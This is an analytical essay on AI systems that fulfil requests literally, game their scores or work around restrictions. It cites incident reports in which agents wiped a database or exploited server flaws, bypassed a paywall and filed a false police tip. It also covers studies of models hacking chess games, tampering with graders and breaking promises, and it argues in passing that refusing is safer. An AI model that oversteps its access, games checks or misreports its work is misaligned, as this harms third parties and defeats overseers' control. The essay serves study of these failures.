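One participant told Siri that he was taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for back pain and asked how many drinks he could have when he went out that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. and labelled it with some of his words. The participant concluded that he could drink until ten, but combining alcohol with an opioid can stop a person's breathing. Siri's mistake only produced an unwanted alarm, and the danger came from how he interpreted it.

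The differences between the assistants suggest that refusing is safer. Alexa failed to give a usable answer in about nine tasks out of ten and led to the fewest harmful decisions. People using Siri, which often displayed web pages, reached a decision in more than three-quarters of tasks and made the largest number of harmful decisions. Siri should have said that it had not answered the OxyContin question.

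Nobody in the study took any of these actions, and the researchers chose situations in which a wrong or partial answer would be dangerous, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Current assistants are also far better at understanding speech and medicine. But the study shows that a question-answering program can affect more than it seems to, because its effects include whatever the listener does next. A patient asking about a drug also has fewer ways to check the answer than Tennant's trainee mechanics had.

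### A guesser in front of the shell

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands, often in a shell. The shell interprets those commands about as literally as it did in the 1970s, although the model is not a literal command interpreter. This resembles Teitelman's story, in that a program that guesses can act on a file system.

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to move the files from one folder into a new one. By Gupta's reconstruction, the agent's command to create the new folder failed, and the agent didn't detect the failure. It then tried to move the files one by one. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows "move" command gives the file the folder's name instead. So the files were all given the same name, and each overwrote the one before it, leaving at most the last.

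The agent understood the request but did not fulfil it, literally or otherwise, so this failure falls outside the three kinds. The agent was wrong about the state of the disk, a possibility that Weld and Etzioni had excluded by assumption. The "move" command, however, was perfectly literal. Listing the directory after trying to create the folder would have exposed the problem before any file moved.

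The same month, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing without permission. But the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by rolling the database back.

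A more literal program would have done less harm here, because Lemkin's instruction was clear and following it to the letter would have meant doing nothing. The failure was closer to disobedience than to any of the three types. A restriction outside the model should have stopped the agent. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on one could not reach the other. It also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. The rollback kept the loss temporary.

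### Claude and the closed doors

Individual accounts of this kind depend on somebody noticing the damage, but for *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic searched its own records for cases. The report describes Claude models exploiting software flaws to run commands on outside servers, submitting a sensitive form, getting around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and using URL shorteners to evade a limit in their own browsing tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, although some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

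Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts how Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder while making up and performing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On July 18 the model reached a page with a police tip form and wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields blank and sent the form.

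This is the agent case closest to literal fulfilment. The model did an example task on a web page and, on a narrow reading, kept to every item on the list of prohibitions. Anthropic interprets the behavior as producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. Like the softbot's tape rule, the list had missed a case. But a model that can write a believable witness statement has presumably learned what a police tip line is for, so it had more than the wording to guide it, and that knowledge did not stop it. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but Anthropic did not discover the incident until September 28. The same behavior would have been harmless on a copy of the form on a test server.

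Most of the other cases fit a pattern that Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, and used it to copy the script's own code. It then found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5, working with a local government's property map, took access tokens from the map's settings file and queried the server behind the map directly.

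In a third case, a researcher at Anthropic was using Mythos 5 for a statistics project when the model obtained a token from a state agency's dashboard and queried the data without paying the fee. This appears to be the incident in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026). In that article, the data were total vote counts from Georgia, and an old version of the agency's website issued tokens to visitors. Anthropic confirmed that nobody had asked the model to request a token and said the model had not accessed individual voter records.

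SHRDLU would have typed "I can't" at each of these points. A literal program stops at an obstacle if it has no plan for getting past it, or if it has a plan but lacks the action to carry it out. Claude had both the plan and the action. In one sense the results resemble literal fulfilment, because Claude completed the stated task by means that the person who set it had not wanted. But each obstacle also indicated what somebody wanted. A fee indicates that the agency wants payment, and a person asked to collect "public data" would probably understand that without being told. Claude treated the fee as something to clear out of the way, much as SHRDLU's planner treated the green block.

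Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report, says Anthropic believes some failures might not have occurred if the tasks had stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. The company also cautions that users give models ambiguous tasks every day. Anthropic runs a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, which helps bring out rare behavior. But the report is a collection of incidents and doesn't show how often the models stopped when they met a restriction, so it can't establish whether persistence is common. Training that rewards finding loopholes may partly explain the behavior.

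Anthropic built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests, and it acknowledged that training the model to behave well is not yet enough alone. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. That protects outside websites by limiting what the model can do, however it interprets its instructions. But as Park points out, a task that requires searching the web for obscure information is hard to imitate offline, so the restriction also removes some of what the evaluations were meant to measure.

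## Whether stronger search turns refusals into harm

SHRDLU typed "I can't" when its planner had nothing left to try, so a better planner would have typed it less often. An old, pessimistic comparison suggests that it would instead have acted like the genie in a story, who grants exactly what the wish states and causes trouble through whatever the wish left out.

### From the monkey's paw to the Outcome Pump

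Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied the comparison to learning machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). By then, programs could learn to beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener expected armed forces to use such machines for push-button war. The machines would have to learn from war games, because nobody could practise on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win by those rules in a way that destroyed the country.

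Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then brings him the money as consolation for the son's death in the machinery.

Wiener's warning applies to machines whose actions are too fast and too final for anyone to step in. In his example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner because the owner finds out six months too late. A slower machine with the same wrong goal would waste only some bottles before the owner could stop it.

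Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, focuses on the power of the search in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. In his example, the mother of the pump's owner is inside a burning building. The pump can't take instructions in English, so the owner shows it the mother's photograph and sets it to favor futures in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

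The pump has a regret button and steers away from futures in which the owner presses it, but a falling beam kills the owner before the button can be pressed. If the owner had forbidden explosions, the mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. The request to get her out sounds safe to a person because a human rescuer would never consider these plans. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains all of human morality, and that a genie who shared our values would not need the wish.

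He sorts genies into those that share our judgment, those for which no wish is safe, and those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". SHRDLU and EXACT would belong in the third group. The argument implies that they would be harmless, so their harmlessness is not evidence against it.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. If the goal is to make people smile, the AI paralyzes their faces into permanent grins. If the goal also rules out tampering with facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

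The argument that stronger search turns refusals into harm has three premises: many outcomes satisfy the words of a typical request, the speaker would accept only a few of them, and a better search finds more of the ones the speaker would reject. The softbot that could free space by deleting either temporary files or a thesis is an example of the first two. The third premise is weaker, because a better search also finds more of the outcomes the speaker would accept.

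### A disk at 94%

Suppose a user tells a planner to bring disk use, now at 94%, below 90%. The planner has five actions and can use each once.

| Action | Points freed |
|---|---|
| Compress the logs | 1 |
| Empty the trash | 2 |
| Make the thesis folder writable | 0 |
| Delete the thesis folder, if it is writable | 6 |
| Copy the thesis folder to tape | 0 |

A planner that can look only one step ahead gets no lower than 92%, by emptying the trash. It refuses, and the thesis survives.

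A planner that can search two steps ahead tries pairs of actions. Compressing the logs and emptying the trash gives 94 − 1 − 2 = 91, which is still too high. Making the thesis folder writable and then deleting it gives 94 − 6 = 88, which is low enough. No other pair works, so the planner deletes the thesis. The one-step planner had the same command, goal and actions, and it left the thesis intact only because it could not search two steps ahead.

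Allowing a third step does not help by itself, because a planner that prefers short plans will still choose the two-step one. Even if the planner had to use exactly three steps, only two of the eight sequences that reach the goal would copy the thesis first.

If we add a dont-disturb constraint against deleting any file that has no copy on tape, the two-step planner refuses, because its only plan breaks the constraint. The three-step planner copies the thesis to tape, makes the folder writable and deletes the original, which leaves the disk at 88%.

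| Steps the planner can search | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuses | refuses |
| 2 | deletes the only copy | refuses |
| 3 | deletes the only copy | copies the thesis, then deletes it |

A weak planner refuses the request, which protects the thesis but leaves the user's disk full. Stronger search lets the planner free up space as the user asked, but the thesis is lost in the process unless the rule is in place.

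The good result lasts only while the rule covers every way of losing the thesis. If an update let the planner empty files as well as delete them, the rule would have the same loophole as the softbot's tape rule. The three-step planner could still find the safe plan, but it would stop after two steps, with the folder writable and the files empty.

The user may not think to mention any of this. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces many badly specified goals to the user's wrong beliefs about what the agent can do. Someone who has used the one-step planner for a year expects the command "get below 90%" to either work or fail harmlessly. They see no reason to protect the thesis, because it is in a read-only folder. But once the planner is upgraded to two steps, it destroys the thesis when given the same command.

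Stronger search would eliminate some refusals but not others. PRECISE rejects the word "neighborhood" because of its matching rules, so a faster computer would not change the result. EXACT refused to mute a call only because it had found no plan, so it would no longer refuse if a stronger search found one.

### How hard the search pushes

The bad outcome in Yudkowsky's story depends heavily on the pump favoring ever greater distances. Far more people leave burning buildings by the stairs or with a firefighter than are thrown out by an explosion, so a pump that only made the mother somewhat more likely to get out would probably produce an ordinary rescue.

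*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a formula that makes this precise for language models trained on people's preferences. It splits the score r that an output receives into two parts:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable the output really is, s is a feature that the score rewards by mistake, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. Training multiplies the probability of each output by exp(r/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A smaller λ makes training favor high scores more strongly.

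Suppose a model can respond honestly, with q = 1 and s = 0, or cheat, with q = 0 and s = 1, and that before training it cheats once in a thousand times. With α = 0.4, the cheat scores 0.6 and the honest response scores 0.4, so training multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(0.2/λ).

| λ | Odds of cheating multiplied by | Share of responses that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
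| 0.02 | 22,026 | 96% |

The score has the same flaw in every row. Hardly anyone would notice it under light pressure, but under heavy pressure the model cheats almost every time. With α = 0.6, the honest response scores higher, and the same heavy pressure nearly eliminates cheating. Pressure helps or hurts depending on which response scores higher, much as extra steps helped or hurt depending on the rule about the tape.

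### Evolved programs and a car that would not merge

Optimizers were exploiting flawed scores long before language models did. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people who evolve programs by making random variations, keeping the highest scorers and repeating. It compares some of the results to a genie that "satisfies the letter of a request".

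Researchers trying to repair a faulty sorting program tested whether the numbers in its output were in order. The repair process settled on a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another case, a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave full marks to it and the other candidates.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compiled a similar list under the name "specification gaming". In one entry, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. SHRDLU also stacked blocks, but it could not have done this because its arm had no action for turning a block over.

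None of these programs understood language or had any notion of a user, so exploiting a score evidently requires neither. But because people contributed the cases for being surprising, the collections can't show how often optimizers exploit their scores, or whether better optimizers do it more.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested that directly in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game). They then trained agents on the flawed rewards using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and measured them on the intended rewards. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

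In one traffic simulation, the intended goal was a short average commute, but the reward was high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from the ramp, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there, which earns a higher reward. For example, suppose ten cars are driving at 60 miles an hour and an eleventh wants to join. If merging slows all eleven to 50, the average speed is 50. If the eleventh never moves, the average is 600/11, or about 54.5, even though its driver never arrives.

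The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it fell suddenly once the agents reached a certain size, so someone who tested only smaller agents would have had little warning. The flawed reward and the intended one also moved together in most cases, which would have made the flaw harder to notice.

More capable agents often exploited a flawed reward more, but not always. In one of the other four cases, Atari agents were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better and earned more of the intended score, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it. One of the five failures is also debatable. The larger pandemic agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. It failed because the intended reward included political cost,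 but some people would call its policy better.

### Language models and their graders

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. This is close to literal fulfilment, except that the model satisfies an automatic check rather than the user's words. Unlike a literal genie, which keeps to the wording of a wish, a language model that cheats may break an explicit instruction to pass the check.

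In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. A player with no honest way to win can play on and lose or resign, which is the chess equivalent of a refusal. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and won no games normally. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its runs.

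The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across a purer case by accident. Its cybersecurity tests ask a model to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system, within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A less capable model would have found nothing else to try and stopped, as the one-step planner did.

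Every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. AISI used another language model to detect cheating, and because that monitor can miss cases, the true rates are probably higher than the reported ones.

The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan ran agents based on 20 models through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and measured the share of runs in which they cheated. Faisal (2026) gives the fuller results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* and explains that cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary.

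| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

One of Gray Swan's cases is nearly the same as the disk example. An agent had to free up space in a cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

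The figures are rough because they come from only 25 scenarios. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of neighboring models is weak evidence of a real difference between them. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise.

### Does the rate follow capability or training?

In Gray Swan's results, several of the most capable models cheat least, which suggests that stronger search alone is not enough to produce cheating. Opus 5.5, an improved successor to Opus 5, cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5 did. AISI also found no clear trend with capability, and concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, strongly influence how often models cheat.

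In the chess result, by contrast, o3 was more capable than o1-preview and hacked far more. The type of task may explain part of the difference. A more capable model has more ways to cheat but less need to. GPT-6.2 Astra can presumably do most of Gray Swan's ordinary tasks honestly, whereas o3 had no honest way to beat Stockfish. A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do when it can't succeed honestly.

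The best evidence about training comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers tested saved versions of o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They examined whether these versions followed their developers' wishes or the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's output in training.

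The grader usually rewards what OpenAI's leadership wants, so the researchers had to separate the two. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents saying the reverse. Training only one copy would have proved little, because documents about honesty might make any model more honest. The difference between the two copies shows whether the grader's rewards or the leadership's wishes influence the model more.

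In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This training run also made the model more capable, so the table alone can't separate the two explanations. Another of the group's experiments comes closer to separating them because it compares models of the same size. The group measured gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before and after other researchers trained it to cheat on tests. On a question of coding style, the gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points. A second model with similar training, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

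Cheating also depends on what an agent has just seen, so a single cheating rate for each model hides variation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents who had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those who had not.

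So how often a model cheats seems to depend more on its training and situation than on its capability. Capability has more influence on how much damage a cheat can do. The evolved program that deleted the answer files could reach only the files on its own machine. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a developer halves the rate of cheating while the damage from each case grows tenfold, expected harm grows fivefold.

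### Knowing what the user meant

An obvious objection to the genie argument is that a system clever enough to find and blow up a gas main can also infer that nobody wants their mother rescued that way. For years, language models have been able to explain what is wrong with the Outcome Pump's solution.

This objection defeats some versions of the argument. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 restatement, uses the Outcome Pump to illustrate advanced AI and warns that a mind that did not evolve with us "wouldn't know what not to do". But language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can usually identify what not to do.

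In a note added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky replied that his point was how much a system's goals would have to include, not what an AI could fail to understand. He also wrote that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI. Bostrom had made the same distinction in 2014, describing an AI that may understand perfectly well that its programmers meant something else, but whose goal is the one they wrote down. The 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* gives the same reply in its title.

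The reply is fair to the 2007 text, which does say that a safe genie must share its owner's values, but it changes what has to be proved. If the system understands the wish, literalness alone no longer leads to disaster. Anyone making the argument must also show that training will fail to make the system act on what it understands. SHRDLU and the shell lacked that understanding and had nothing it could influence, so their record can't settle whether training will fail. Language models can provide some evidence because they have the understanding.

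Some models understand their instructions and violate them anyway. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, describes a user who asked for a random odd number, while a stray note in the input indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and returned 4. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

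These are individual transcripts, and the general pattern is less clear. The models in AISI's tests often wrote no reasoning about the cheat. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said a prohibited action was allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect real misunderstanding.

Stating the rules plainly is one way to test whether a model cheats only because it lacks them. If so, the cheating should stop, whereas a model that already has the rules and disregards them should cheat as much as before. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tried this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The cheating rate was 33.0% with no warning and 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed the prohibited behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

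The warnings eliminated about three-quarters of the cheating, so clear instructions affect these models a great deal. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings increased cheating in four. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. This resembles the Outcome Pump story, in which the owner ruled out explosions and the mother fell from a window.

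The rate may have dropped to 8.5% because the models gave the instruction more weight once it was clear, or because the threat of automatic failure changed which behavior they expected to be rewarded. In the second case, a model acting only to pass would also have cheated less.

The same question applies to Gray Swan's low rates. Apollo Research notes that frontier models are visibly misbehaving less, and asks whether they are becoming aligned or just better at doing what they believe their grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues also found that models can recognize a test of this. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a trap and wrote the code that the user would prefer.

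On a full disk, both kinds of model would spare the thesis while someone was checking, but only the model that cared about the user's wishes would also spare it when it expected nobody to look. An ordinary honesty test may not tell them apart. The late version of o3 broke its promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and a tester who saw only that figure would not have known about the 87%.

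## Leaving out the model of human minds: what the record says about behaviorist genies

The late version of o3 kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed its grader rewarded. A system with no idea of how people judge its work could not adapt to them in this way. That is part of the appeal of the behaviorist genie, a proposed AI that would know a lot about materials and machines but very little about minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the idea in *Behaviorist genie*, a page on Arbital, a website for explaining AI safety and mathematics. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. "Behaviorist" refers to B. F. Skinner and other psychologists who avoided discussing what goes on inside a mind.

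### What the genie may model

The designers would approve a class of simple models of minds and keep the genie from building more detailed ones. An approved model might still include the facts that people type commands, need air and break bones when they fall, but nothing about what persuades them.

Arbital lists five aims for such a design:

- (a) Avoid "mindcrime" when modelling humans. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be conscious, and the genie could make it suffer.
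- (b) Avoid modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilizations. A genie that imagined a hostile mind in detail, threats included, might give in to the threats.
- (c) Avoid manipulating the programmers.
- (d) Avoid mindcrime in the genie's own internal processes.
- (e) Make self-improvement somewhat harder, presumably because an AI that reasons poorly about minds would struggle to redesign its own.

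One of the two kinds of design Yudkowsky considers is a genie that may rewrite its own code and has an internal detector for problems that are about to require a model of a mind. The detector sends those problems to the approved models. It must also catch indirect cases, where the genie is modelling something that people have partly shaped. The designers would also need a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test must have no loopholes and still pass enough computations for the genie to work.

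The other design runs on an algorithm that its designers understand, and it cannot improve itself. The designers choose its abilities and give it little capacity to model people. Human monitors might have to approve each new subject before the genie could study it. Yudkowsky admits that this would take a lot of vigilance, especially if the genie tried to open a new area of human modelling every second. If each check took a minute, sixty people would have to be checking at once.

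Yudkowsky says that even if designers could keep a genie from modeling human minds, they would still need to solve most of the theory of genies and of corrigibility, which means making an AI that accepts correction and shutdown. He hopes the restriction would make this significantly easier without making the genie too weak for "game-changing achievements". He calls the restriction very severe, because it rules out obvious ways for the AI to help with research on AI and on human values.

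Yudkowsky later wrote a list of safety principles for a work of fiction, a project he mentions in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reprints the list, which includes behaviorism among more than a dozen principles. Others tell the designers to set bounded tasks and to make the AI stop at the first adequate solution. The text accepts that the attempt at behaviorism may fail, and relies on the other principles to limit the damage.

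### Looking good and being good

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes a longer case for AI that does not model people. Its main argument is that audits of such an AI are more reliable. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people first inspect its designs for some invented cities. If the AI knows nothing about what people approve of, a design that looks good probably is good, but an AI that has learned what people approve of may have fitted the design to what the inspectors like.

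In a hypothetical case, half of all designs are good, and the inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The share of approved designs that are good is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. If the AI's knowledge of the inspectors raises the approval rate for bad designs to 80%, that share falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, even though the inspectors are as careful as before. An approved design is then only slightly more likely to be good than one picked at random.

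The concern has some experimental support. *Observation Interference* (2024) cites two studies in which training language models to earn human approval taught them to mislead people. Much simpler systems can do this too. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, people judged video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Its model of humans was just a small network that predicted which clips people would prefer. A model that simple could easily end up in an approved class.

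Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. Developers who reject designs that look bad and then rebuild the system gradually select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when someone rebuilds the system, not throughout the system's search.

Another argument for leaving out the model of human minds is that if the designers make a mistake, an AI that knows what people want may fail in worse ways than one that doesn't. OpenAI had a small accident like this while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward. In a puzzle solver, this would have produced bad solutions, but GPT-2's raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and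 noticed only when training had finished.

Manipulation is the most important item on their list. An AI that can predict people's mistakes can use those predictions to get past a security check or win over an operator. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, "dual-use". An AI could use it to settle a conflict between two people or manipulate both of them.

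### Christiano's objections and the later debate

In a comment below the Arbital page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said the idea didn't deserve much attention because it was so unlikely to matter. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought this would require a very well-coordinated world, or a well-coordinated group in control of it, and the failure of every reasonable approach to controlling AI.

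Later developments support this objection. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated environments would be less likely to form human models than one trained on human text and video. But the leading systems are now language models trained on human writing. Some researchers want such systems to know more about minds. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls theory of mind a crucial topic for the field, though it also raises the question of whether AI should have it.

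Christiano also objected that the restriction wouldn't make control much easier. He found it hard to imagine an AI that its designers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He called that "a super scary bug" that would probably cause trouble some other way. The softbot that deletes a thesis supports his point, since it does damage without thinking about people. But designers may not know that their AI has a bug, and an AI that knows little about people has fewer ways to cause harm if it does. So the restriction could still be useful as a second line of defence.

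*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for leaving out human models had changed. He thought people might learn to tell an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of telling legitimate thoughts about people from manipulative ones. If a rule forbids all thoughts about people, a monitor only has to make the first, easier distinction.

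Shah mostly accepted this for systems somewhat more capable than humans, but for far more capable ones he thought the approach more frightening than the alternative, because an AI seeking more resources would have a reason to learn about the people around it and might learn very fast. He also thought overseers should judge an AI's reasoning as well as its answers, and both men agreed that such feedback would teach the AI about people. A developer may therefore have to give up some oversight to keep the AI ignorant of people. Neither man thought the approach likely to succeed. Garrabrant wanted more work on it because he was not satisfied with any plan and its risks differ in kind from those of the others.

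Christiano returned to the subject the same year in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information*. He considered hiding facts about people from an AI so that it could not predict what a person would say and would therefore answer questions honestly. He concluded that the facts would leak in anyway, since any object people have made carries some information about how they think. He was also uneasy about any safety method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system.

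### The argument from the old interpreters

Nobody has built a behaviorist genie, so the old interpreters are tempting as evidence. A supporter of the proposal could argue as follows:

1. SHRDLU, PRECISE and EXACT had almost no human model.
2. Their failures did little harm, and none of them manipulated a user.
3. Their failures did little harm because they had no human model.
4. A far more capable AI would be just as harmless if its designers kept human models out.

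The first premise is true. SHRDLU kept track of what the user had mentioned, and that was about the extent of it.

The second claim is true of these three programs but not of literal interpreters in general. Like SHRDLU, the shell has no model of human minds, and people lose files when they use it. The flight computer in the Cali crash had no such model either.

None of these programs manipulated anyone, but manipulation would not have helped them reach their goals. SHRDLU's plans for stacking blocks would have worked no better if the user had believed something false. EXACT's plans consisted of button presses on a telephone. Testing whether leaving out a model of human minds prevents manipulation would require a program that could reach its goal more easily by manipulating someone.

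The third premise is the hardest to defend, because the old interpreters had other limits that could explain the same result. They searched shallowly, could affect very little and worked in small, hand-built worlds.

### Four systems without a human model

Other programs lacked a human model but did not share all of those limits.

| System | Search | Goal | What it can affect | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
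| SHRDLU | Shallow | A typed command | Toy blocks on a screen | Refused some commands and moved blocks nobody had mentioned, without harm |
| Chess engine | Very deep | Checkmate, as the rules define it | Its own pieces, by legal moves | Loses or draws, without harm |
| Evolutionary optimizer | Broad | A test score that leaves things out | The test and the files around it | Passed without doing the task, in one case by deleting the answer files |
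| Planning agent with file access | Moderate | "Free some disk space" | A user's files | Predicted: deletes the only copy of a thesis |

A chess engine such as Stockfish examines millions of positions a second and beats every human player, yet its failures are as harmless as SHRDLU's. Its only output is a legal move, and because the rules of chess define winning exactly, a plan that reaches checkmate can't turn out to be something the user didn't want.

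Strictly speaking, the engine does have a model of its opponent, though one that fits on a single line:

value of a position = max over the engine's moves of (min over the opponent's replies)

The engine rates each move as if the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the engine. Suppose one move sets a trap that gains 9 points if the opponent falls for it and loses 1 point if not, while a plain move gains 1 point either way. The engine plays the plain move, even against a beginner who would fall for the trap nine times out of ten.

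A chess engine that assumes its opponent will always make the best move is close to what Yudkowsky proposes, a system with powerful search and an approved, very simple model of another mind. The assumption is safe in chess because, if the search is exact and the opponent plays worse than assumed, the engine does at least as well as it expected. A program that takes requests from people has no such guarantee, and it would be useless if it assumed that its user would always do the worst possible thing.

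*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contrasts surprising solutions like Move 37, a winning idea from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended, with those that exploit a bug in a simulator. The paper concludes that an agent has to understand its user's intentions to produce the first kind and avoid the second. AlphaGo could play Move 37 without understanding anyone's intentions because the rules of Go already separate the two kinds, but nobody has written such rules for most other tasks.

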